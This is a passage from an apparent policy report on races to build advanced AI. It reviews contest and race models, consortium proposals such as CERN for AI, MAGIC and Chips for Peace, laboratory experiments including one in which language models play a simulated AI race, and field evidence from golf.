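The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing risk does. Safety research advances at g times the top speed of capability research, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race side by side. If racing makes profits grow by 4% a year and safety research advances at half the top speed of capability research, the threshold is a 2% yearly risk of disaster. Firms that can react to each other might therefore race less hard than those in Gan's model, but we can't tell from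 a model of two firms whether a fourth firm would make restraint harder.

### A cautious public developer

A government could use its compute to build advanced AI itself instead of sharing it out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list "cautious public entry" among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, the argument is that a public project designed to put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to behave more cautiously. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach causes its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A public project could make that commitment more easily than a company whose investors expect it to win.

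In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the value of the prize, B is what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up, unless they are already at their limit.

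Large restraint does somewhat better. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. But the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals and has little more than a 1% chance of winning the prize.

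Those results describe making one of the racing labs cautious. Adding a cautious public lab to three private ones is less useful. If each lab brings its own danger, the public lab adds a little risk and hardly any competition, because everyone knows it will finish last. The private labs go on as before, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 75.5%. Polborn's model gives another reason for doubt, because the most reckless developer determines the risk in that model and another developer's caution doesn't reduce it.

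A public developer would therefore need to be cautious and still have a good chance of winning. This resembles the large one-sided subsidy in the model by Jensen and colleagues, where one developer has so much cheap compute that it can be careful and stay ahead. It would be extremely expensive, given what frontier developers already spend. A public project with only enough compute to come close to winning could make things worse, because the private labs might neglect safety to beat it.

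The project's purpose also matters, because a government trying to win a contest between nations may want victory more than any company does. In Polborn's model, a single entrant with a stronger desire to win is enough to make every developer more reckless. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a cheaper option, which is to give private developers a discount on compute if they commit to a certain level of safety. But the same chips serve both safety and performance, so the government would have to check how developers used them.

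## Consortium proposals: sharing the machines or sharing the results

Governments that pool computing power must decide who owns what it produces. If each member keeps its own results, the consortium is just another way of supplying compute, and the earlier findings about price cuts and free allotments still apply. If members share the results, each has less to gain from winning the race. Existing proposals differ on whether members share results and whether they may keep racing outside the consortium.

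### Who gets the compute and who owns the results

CERN is the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone. "CERN for AI" has become a popular but vague phrase for something similar. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage defines the phrase but lists many questions his definition leaves open, including what the project's goals would be, who would belong to it, and what companies and countries would get for joining.

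*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by a Brussels think tank, specifies many of these details. The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The founding members would be European countries and Canada. Compute would go to research programmes, not to countries. Some programmes would fund outside universities and companies, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work. The institution could also rent out spare capacity.

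The institution would publish its models openly at first. If they became too dangerous to publish openly, it would license them to approved companies, and later it might offer them only as a service. Companies that paid for a programme could get part of the rights to its results. The plan does not stop members from building frontier models elsewhere, and one of its aims is to help European industry compete.

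Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much stricter arrangement in which MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing. They suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, which a developer with a million H100 chips could perform in about an hour. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs, and member states would check on each other. MAGIC's own scientists would use the compute, though in some versions a "compute bank" would also let others use some of it remotely.

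MAGIC's members would share its benefits equitably. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. Racing to build advanced AI outside the consortium would be illegal, but companies could still make narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would leave development to private companies, which would own what they make. The United States and its allies would hold these companies to common safety standards, but the companies could keep racing within those rules. The countries that gain most from frontier AI would have to share the benefits with other members. Recipients could choose from options such as subsidised use of AI models, dedicated capacity for running them, and cash. Members would deny chips and large amounts of cloud computing to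 countries that stayed out.

### What exists in 2026

Seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the nearest thing to a CERN for AI, on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), calls it a public-private initiative to advance European research in sovereign AI. It combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

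That is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report, puts the initiative's compute at 100 million chip-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. If those are H100s, they come to about 2% of what the smallest of the five frontier developers compared earlier had at the end of 2025.

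The European Commission has taken several smaller steps. In October 2025 it presented a strategy for AI in science as a step towards a CERN for AI. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the €30–35 billion plan, replied in *The RAISE trilemma* that the strategy was trying to do too many things at once. RAISE, the virtual institute that came out of the strategy, was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Commission has also opened a competition, announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), to fund one project to train a frontier model.

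No government has set up MAGIC or agreed to a worldwide moratorium, although the idea has public support. Roussel and colleagues cite an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Of the Americans the institute polled, 64% thought nobody should develop it before then.

No group of countries has adopted all of Chips for Peace either. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) describes what may be the nearest counterpart, an American-led diplomatic framework on AI that Israel and Qatar joined in January 2026.

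### How much of the prize rivals must share

Suppose two developers with equal costs compete for a prize of 1, with r = 1. They agree to pool a share s of the prize and split it equally, whoever wins. Since both get their half of the pool anyway, they compete only for the remaining 1 − s. Each spends (1 − s)/4, so total private spending is

(1 − s) / 2.

When the laggard's costs are three times the leader's, the two rivals spend a total of 0.375. Equal compute with no pooling raises that to 0.5. Pooling 10% of the prize lowers it to 0.45, and pooling 25% returns it to 0.375, so equal compute reduces private spending only if the rivals pool more than a quarter of the prize.

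Cutting decisiveness by a quarter would also break even for this gap, because spending by evenly matched rivals depends on decisiveness multiplied by the prize at stake. The two changes can be combined, so if shared compute cut decisiveness by 15%, pooling 12% of the prize would be enough to break even.

The table gives the necessary shares when a government closes the gap by lowering the laggard's cost.

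| Laggard's cost relative to leader's | Share that keeps private spending from rising | Share that keeps total compute from rising | Leader's expected profit before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 9 | 64% | 80% | 0.81 |

The last column shows why a leader might refuse. If evenly matched rivals pooled the whole prize and split it equally, they would have no reason to spend anything, and each would get 0.5. A leader with a threefold cost advantage already expects 0.56 from competing. But the two developers' combined profit rises from 0.625 when they compete to 1 when they pool everything, so a 75–25 split in the leader's favor would leave both better off.

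That deal doesn't require equal compute. If the threefold cost gap remains and the developers pool a quarter of the prize, their spending falls from 0.375 to 0.28. Adding equal compute raises it back to 0.375. In this model, then, sharing results calms the race more when the members don't also share machines.

The pooled share has the same effect on spending whoever receives it, as long as the winner can't keep it, so the money could go to countries outside the race. But the contribution must depend on winning, because a flat membership fee doesn't change the reward for winning. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing would meet this condition if countries whose companies won had to pay more, though O'Keefe sets no rate. A CERN for AI would share only its own results, so it wouldn't reduce what OpenAI or Google could win. MAGIC would pool nearly everything that comes from advanced AI.

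Some parts of the prize, such as military advantage or national prestige, may be impossible to pool. If profits make up 60% of the prize and are the only part rivals can share, sharing a quarter of the whole prize means sharing 42% of the profits.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share its discoveries gradually in return for a promise not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology.

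Two states are trying to reach transformative AI, and neither knows how many discoveries that will take. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, and the leader gets the whole benefit of any that only it has. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains in every later period, and the other state loses.

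Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them never changes. The leader keeps the last discovery, the one that completes transformative AI. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends permanently and each state does what it would have done without the bargain.

Both states can gain from sharing results. The leader is certain to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also rarer, because only one state is experimenting and the other uses technology that already works.

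In Stafford and Trager's main example, the bargain holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, which they call the Goldilocks effect. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader won't keep sharing because it has too little to fear from a race.

The example assumes that losing harms a state four times as much per period as winning benefits it. If the harm only equals the benefit, the laggard accepts the bargain and the leader rejects it, whatever the size of the gap. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement possible, because they give the leader a reason to prevent a race.

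The Goldilocks effect appears only when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind either accepts the bargain or gives up without a bargain, so a wide gap prevents a race. If they are worth a great deal, both states race regardless of the gap.

Giving the laggard public compute could therefore either create an agreement or destroy one. Moving it from three discoveries behind to two would make the bargain possible, but moving it to one behind would end it. If the two states were level, the leader would have nothing to offer. However, compute isn't the same as knowledge, and Stafford and Trager assume that both states have the same chance of a discovery whenever they do research. More compute would probably raise the laggard's chance, making the leader more willing to bargain and the laggard less willing. The gap at which both would agree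 might therefore become wider.

Stafford and Trager also ask whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Payments let the gap grow, and once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before that point. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the agreement fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard always stays close enough to resume the race. Cash fails in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In other cases, cash works and sharing knowledge does not.

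The bargain can work even if the states can't monitor each other perfectly. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still keep to the bargain when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents would do serious harm, because secret research is then less worthwhile. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard couldn't tell whether the leader was cheating.

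The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a ban on spreading weapons technology. Several countries that could soon have built a bomb objected, and the final text promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

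The treaty shows that states will make such a trade, but whether the trade itself prevented proliferation is less clear. Security guarantees also mattered. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of those studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

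### Publishing every finding

Gan considers a simpler way to share results, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. All the labs then work from the same frontier, and research by any one of them advances it for everyone. Gan proves that the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set.

This happens partly because no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. In the three-lab race, each lab counted only a third of the danger its speed added. On a shared frontier, it also gets only a third of the time saving, so it weighs time against danger as the whole industry would.

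In Gan's scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Most of the reduction comes from removing the reward for speed, which cuts the probability to 12% even when the labs keep separate frontiers.

The proof requires labs to publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does. At Gan's baseline decisiveness, a six-month lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 44%, which brings back part of the reason to hurry. Private research has a similar effect because a lab can get ahead with findings it doesn't publish. Publication also gives the findings to foreign rivals, who aren't included in Gan's model. Sharing the findings only among one country's labs would require a way to keep them from everyone else.

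The European plans would release only some results. Petropoulos and colleagues would stop publishing models as these became more dangerous. That is sensible protection against misuse, but it would weaken the calming effect of sharing just when a race was most dangerous. EFAI is meant to be an open laboratory, but leading companies could use its findings while keeping their own secret, and they would still compete over everything they had not published.

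### Cheating members, outsiders and a single project

A member might take what the consortium shares and then leave. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country break the rules and keep the shared chips or models. The proposed remedy is inspection, backed by the threat of expulsion and loss of access to frontier hardware and software. Petropoulos and colleagues would likewise suspend or expel members that passed on technology without permission.

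Expulsion works only while a member depends on the others, but that dependence may have a drawback. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that can't resume the race can't make the leader keep sharing. Stafford and Trager treat access to a leader's models over the internet as a form of payment, like cash, and O'Keefe includes subsidised access among the benefits he suggests. The leader can safely offer this access because it can switch it off, but the laggard may not trust it for that reason. Handing over chips would protect the laggard better, but it creates the danger that O'Keefe describes.

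Countries or companies outside the agreement could also keep racing. To see how this would affect a consortium that shares results, suppose three developers in the basic model each have a unit cost of 1 and compete for a prize of 1, with r = 1, and two of them agree to split the whole prize if either wins.

| Arrangement | Two members' spending | Outsider's spending | Total | Outsider's chance of winning |
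|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 33% |
| Two share results but decide separately | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 67% |
| Two merge into one project | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |

Sharing the prize halves total spending because each member leaves most of the effort to the other, but it also doubles the outsider's chance of winning. The outsider's expected profit quadruples, while the members' does not rise. A merged project competes harder because it gets the full benefit of its effort. Members worried about an outsider would therefore prefer a joint laboratory to a promise to share, even though the promise calms the race more.

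MAGIC would forbid advanced AI development outside the consortium. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies that includes MAGIC, relies on a worldwide limit on training compute to keep the consortium out of a race. Hausenloy and colleagues would start with the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development. Members would track advanced chips and deny them to countries that refused to join. The limit would have to come down as better methods allowed developers to do more with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

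Chips for Peace depends on the allies' control of the chip supply, which O'Keefe admits may not last. If China builds its own chip industry, the plan would be seriously weaker unless China joined, and O'Keefe is open to China joining.

Roussel and colleagues answer critics who think no country would stop while others continued. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it paused alone. In the model described earlier, a leader that fears a catastrophe enough pauses anyway, though the laggard may still race.

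Putting all advanced AI in one project creates different problems. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would make it somewhat less secure. To show that a large project can keep secrets, they cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 people at its peak. It is a poor example because Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb's design while the project was still running.

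Whoever controlled such a project could also become very powerful. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight but otherwise relies on world leaders and experts to decide what is safe. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the governance of their smaller institution in more detail. A board of member governments would appoint and could dismiss its director, major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and independent experts would audit the work.

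O'Keefe doubts that countries would trust an international body to regulate their AI industries directly, so Chips for Peace leaves enforcement to national governments. This avoids concentrating power in one project but lets the race continue. O'Keefe also concedes that governments may be lenient towards their own leading companies.

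## Laboratory experiments on unequal contestants and AI races

The models in the preceding sections assume that rivals work out their best strategy and follow it, which experiments can test. Volunteers play the same games for real money, and the experimenter decides how unequal the players are, so other differences between them are unlikely to explain the results. The drawback is that the players are mostly students or online volunteers, not people who run AI companies, and they have only a few pounds at stake.

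### What equal and unequal rivals spend

*An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2009) reports a close test of the basic model at a London university. Players competed in pairs for 30 rounds, with a new random opponent each time. In each round they received 300 tokens and could bid any number of them for a prize worth 200. Each token bid added coloured balls to a virtual bag, and the computer drew one ball to pick the winner, so this was a Tullock contest with r = 1.

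In the equal version, both players got one ball per token. In the unequal version, the stronger player got seven balls per token and the weaker player three, which has the same effect on spending as a cost gap of 7 to 3. Thirty people took part in each version.

| Player | Predicted bid | Average bid, rounds 1–10 | Average bid, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 50 | 119.5 | 85.4 |
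| Stronger player | 42 | 115.5 | 62.1 |
| Weaker player | 42 | 100.9 | 61.4 |

In the last ten rounds, equal pairs spent a total of 171 tokens and unequal pairs spent 123. Equality therefore raised spending by 38%, twice the 19% that the model predicts. In the first ten rounds it raised spending by only 10%, so the effect grew as people learned the game. Within unequal pairs, the stronger and weaker players bid almost the same amount, as the model predicts for r = 1.

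The weaker players were split in a way the averages don't show. Almost a third of their bids were 20 tokens or less, compared with 9% of bids between equals, while other weaker players bid far more than the model predicts. Some people gave up and others kept bidding high, whereas in the model everyone bids a little less.

Closing the gap also helped the weaker player less than the model predicts. In the model, the weaker player's expected profit rises from 18 to 50 tokens. In the experiment it rose from about 3 to 15, because the harder competition took away most of the gain. The stronger player's profit fell from 74 to 15.

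In two other versions, one player bid first and the other saw that bid before responding. A strong player who moves first should bid 86 tokens, enough to make the rival give up. In about 40% of cases, the first player bid between 60 and 100 and the rival bid almost nothing, but many other rivals responded with very large bids. Fonseca's profit figures imply that equal pairs spent about 169 tokens in total and unequal pairs about 118, so inequality reduced spending about as much as it did when both players bid at once.

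### Why people overbid

In contest experiments, people regularly spend more than would maximise their profit. *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) cites a review of 30 experiments, in 28 of which people spent significantly more than predicted.

Inexperience explains part of this overbidding. Equal players in Fonseca's experiment cut their bids by more than a quarter over the 30 rounds, but at the end they still bid 71% more than predicted. The way payoffs are presented may matter too. Fonseca describes an earlier experiment by Shogren and Baik in which players saw a table of expected payoffs and bid about what theory predicts.

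Another possible reason is that people dislike earning less than their opponent. Fonseca uses other researchers' estimates of how common this dislike is to calculate that it could explain many of the bids above 50 but none above 100. About a quarter of the bids between equals were above 100, and a player who bids that much against a matching bid loses money on average.

In this experiment, equal pairs overspent by 71% and unequal pairs by 47%. Because these percentages differ, overbidding affects comparisons between policies, and making contestants equal raised spending by more than the model predicts. Fonseca cites a similar finding by Davis and Reilly, whose players overbid less after a contestant who valued the prize more highly joined the contest.

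In the basic model, a 16% fall in decisiveness cancels the extra spending from closing a gap of 7 to 3. With the totals Fonseca observed, the fall would have to be about 28%. That figure assumes that people overbid by the same proportion in a less decisive contest, which this experiment didn't test.

Companies may overbid less than students do, because lenders and finance departments can restrain them. But a developer that wants to win for its own sake, like the teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model, would also spend more than its profits justify.

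### Helping the weaker side with caps and tie-breaks

Contest organisers can favour the weaker player without making the two equal. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tests two ways of doing this in an all-pay auction, where the higher bid always wins. At the University of Bonn, 240 people each played 40 rounds, half of them as the stronger player and half as the weaker. The prize was worth 180 to the stronger player and 60 to the weaker one, which discourages the weaker player as much as having three times the stronger player's costs would.

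One method was a strict cap of 29 on bids. Under this cap the weaker player can match the stronger player's highest bid and win half the time. Half of 60 is 30, so a bid of 29 is just worth making. In theory both players therefore bid 29, which raises total bids from 40 to 58. The other method was a looser cap of 53, combined in some versions with a rule that favoured the weaker player when bids were tied.

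| Rule | Stronger player's bid | Weaker player's bid | Total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 33.3 | 12.4 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| Cap of 29, even chances in a tie | 25.2 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 58.0 |
| Cap of 53, even chances in a tie | 35.2 | 17.5 | 52.8 | 40.0 |
| Cap of 53, weaker player wins 5 ties in 6 | 25.7 | 26.1 | 51.9 | 80.3 |
| Cap of 53, weaker player wins every tie | 27.0 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 68.6 |

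The averages come from the second half of each player's time in a role, after some practice. The weaker players bid more when the rules helped them, but the stronger players bid less. As a result, the strict cap left total bids unchanged, and the favourable tie-breaks raised them much less than theory predicts. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues had predicted increases in total bids, but none was statistically significant. With only six independent groups of players under each rule, though, they could easily have missed a rise of 10 or 20%.

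Part of the shortfall under the strict cap arose because theory predicted that everyone would bid the maximum, so any mistake lowered the total. Over the whole experiment, 22% of the weaker players' bids were zero. The stronger players' response to unfavourable ties was more surprising. When the weaker player won five ties in six, theory predicted that the stronger player would bid slightly more than under even ties, but the stronger players' average bid fell from 35 to 26.

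This is encouraging for anyone who wants to help a laggard without provoking the leader. But the experiment didn't include a case where both players valued the prize equally, so it can't test the earlier prediction that completely closing a threefold gap would triple spending in an all-pay auction.

### When unlike teams compete

*Not all Group Members are created Equal* (Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues, 2018), a study from the University of Nottingham, seems to contradict the discouragement effect. In the experiment, 258 people in Siena competed in teams of three. Pairs of teams competed for 45 rounds, each with a prize of 300 tokens that the winners shared equally. In a uniform team, every member's tokens counted double. In a mixed team, one member's tokens counted once, another's twice and the third's three times.

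If everyone is selfish, only the most able member of a mixed team should spend anything, while the others save their tokens and hope to share the prize. A mixed team would then have a 3 to 2 advantage over a uniform one, and each team should spend 24 tokens a round. Two teams of the same kind should spend 25 each.

In practice, teams spent far more than that, and they spent the most when a mixed team faced a uniform one. The average was 93.3 tokens in those contests, compared with 79.8 when two mixed teams met and 67.2 when two uniform teams met. Only the difference between 93.3 and 67.2 is statistically significant (p = 0.028).

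The result is weaker evidence against the discouragement effect than it first appears, because the mixed and uniform teams turned out to be evenly matched. Members of the mixed teams shared the effort almost equally, so their average token counted for about as much as a uniform team's. Theory predicted that the uniform teams would win 40% of the time, but they won 49.8%. Fallucchi and colleagues also cite a team experiment by Brookins and colleagues in which average ability did differ between the teams, and effort was higher when the teams were balanced.

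The extra spending in the Siena experiment may be an effect of unfamiliarity. Fallucchi and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to predict how a team unlike their own will behave. Spending was less stable when unlike teams met, changing by 32 tokens from one round to the next, compared with 26 when like teams met. The extra spending shrank somewhat over the 45 rounds, which is consistent with the teams learning about each other.

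Public compute might bring university consortia or state-backed laboratories into competition with private companies. If unfamiliar rivals provoke extra spending, these newcomers could intensify the race even if the gap between the strongest and the weakest stayed the same. But this experiment had only 14 or 15 contests of each type, and its players were not choosing how to respond to a newcomer.

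### Do equal rivals settle more readily?

Equal rivals may fight harder, but they also have more to gain from settling. Kimbrough and colleagues tested whether this leads them to settle. Before competing for a prize of 100, two players could agree to let a coin flip decide who got it. If both agreed, the result was binding. Otherwise, they competed. The coin flip was worth an average of 50 to each player.

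The players' strengths were either 4 to 1 or 1.5 to 1. At 4 to 1, the stronger player expects a profit of 64 from the contest, so it should refuse the coin flip. At 1.5 to 1, it expects only 36 and should accept. It should switch from refusing to accepting when its advantage falls below about 2.4 to 1. In theory, then, narrowing a gap from threefold to twofold could take the players from always competing to always settling, which would cut spending to zero.

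The behaviour of the 180 participants was less clear-cut. The coin flip prevented some, but not all, contests between nearly equal players. It also prevented some contests between very unequal players, even though the stronger player could expect to earn more by fighting.

Parity can reduce total spending in this way only if it prevents enough contests to offset the higher spending in those that remain. In the model, the two players together spend 32 tokens per contest when their strengths are 4 to 1 and 48 when they are 1.5 to 1. Total spending therefore falls only if the more equal players fight more than a third less often. If strengths went from 3 to 1 to fully equal, contests would have to become more than a quarter less frequent.

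Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, compared two ways of reaching a deal. Their main experiment had 288 participants, whose costs of effort differed by a ratio of either 5 to 4 or 7 to 2. In one version, each player demanded a share of the prize, and they fought if the demands totaled more than the prize. Greater inequality led to more fights in this version.

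In the other version, the computer mediated by proposing a split based on the players' strengths, about 56–44 for the small gap and 78–22 for the large one. With these proposals, inequality had no significant effect on how often people fought. Mediation prevented more fights than free bargaining when the gap was large, but it could lead to more fights when the gap was small.

Weaker players were more likely than stronger ones to reject the mediator's proposal. With the large gap, those who rejected it gave up 22% of the prize, although they could expect only about 5% from fighting. In the coin-flip experiment, weaker players almost always accepted an even chance. A laggard may therefore accept equal terms but refuse terms that reflect its weakness, even if refusing leaves it worse off. Equal access could make a settlement easier because the leader might then accept an equal division too.

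In both experiments, the computer enforced every agreement. Real AI developers would have to check for themselves that their rivals had stopped competing, which is a serious obstacle to a deal. When bargaining failed in the experiment by Herbst and colleagues, the more unequal players spent less on the fight that followed, as the basic model predicts.

### Safe and unsafe choices in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report an experiment designed specifically to study AI races. Pairs of online volunteers played the heads of rival companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a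 race lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 60% chance of losing everything.

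Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time under both maximums, and their choice of gamble was little help in predicting their choices in the race. Domingos and Han later added the 10% version, in which the figure was 64%.

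The rules may explain why a ninefold difference in the maximum risk had so little effect. If both players always play safe in a nine-round race, each expects 59 points. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that is enough to win the whole prize, and even under the 90% maximum it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. That player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points. The rivals start level and the smallest lead wins everything, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that races are most dangerous under these conditions.

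After these null results, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Recklessness may spread from one player to the other, but part of the pattern may be that some pairs were more reckless throughout. When Domingos and Han accounted for each pair's general level of recklessness in a separate analysis, the association was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

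The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. In a model that included the player's first-round choice, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without that variable, the effect was smaller and not significant (−0.238, p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round.

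Across all situations combined, the sign reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development (coefficients of 0.106 and 0.065), although these estimates weren't significant at the 5% level. They don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. Players get ahead in this game by making unsafe moves, so the reversal could arise because the leaders include many people who were reckless from the start.

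The experiment offers little direct evidence about equal access because access never varied. All players started level and could choose between the same two speeds, so any gap between them came from their own choices. A better test would let one randomly chosen player in each pair move faster, then give the other player the same speed and observe what changed.

Even if being ahead does make players more careful, closing a gap wouldn't necessarily make a race safer. Suppose level players choose unsafe development half the time. With a coefficient of −0.296, a player one step ahead would do so 43% of the time and a player one step behind 57%. Closing the gap would make the laggard more careful and the leader less careful by the same amount, so the average would stay at 50%. The effect on disaster risk would then depend on whose carelessness was more dangerous, and the race models with safety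 differ on that point.

The pattern of following a rival could matter more for policy. If it is causal, persuading one developer to be careful would also make its competitor more careful. That would strengthen the case for Jensen and colleagues' idea of offering compute discounts to developers that commit to safety measures. But in this game, one player's setback did not harm the other. People might behave differently if their unsafe choices could also ruin their rival, as they could in a real disaster.

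### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, put seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the same race. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 60 sets of choices for each model with those of the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
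| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but didn't play like a person. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, accounting for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

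Claude Sonnet 5 was the most similar to people in this respect, at 51%, though it chose unsafe development much less often. Claude Opus 5's choices depended mainly on the size of the risk. It almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The size of the risk affected people's choices far less.

People also differed from one another more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

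The models made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks rather than highly cautious. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play. A simulated AI race could therefore look calm or reckless largely because of the prompt's wording.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave their main comprehension test to a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17%. The seven models in the comparison may have understood the game better, but their choices alone are not enough to establish that.

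Pham and colleagues also varied the number of companies in the race, which bears on whether public compute would make a race less safe by bringing in new developers. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies, but the payoffs in each round also changed with that number, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

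## Field data from sport, prize competitions and industry

Economists have used records of real-world contests, such as those among professional golfers or manufacturers, to see whether rivals try harder when they are closer in strength. These competitors know their contests well and have much more at stake than the few pounds on offer in a laboratory, but researchers can rarely choose how unequal they are. None of the studies below varied access to a shared input such as compute. The gaps were mostly in ability or technology, so the results are better evidence about the discouragement effect than about any particular way of closing a gap.

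### Playing against Tiger Woods

The best-known field evidence for the discouragement effect comes from men's golf. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, whose dominance then cut everyone else's chance of winning. When Woods played, other golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament, where a good score is around 280. Woods won $54.5 million between 1999 and 2006, and Brown estimates in *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) that about $6 million of it came from his rivals' weaker play.

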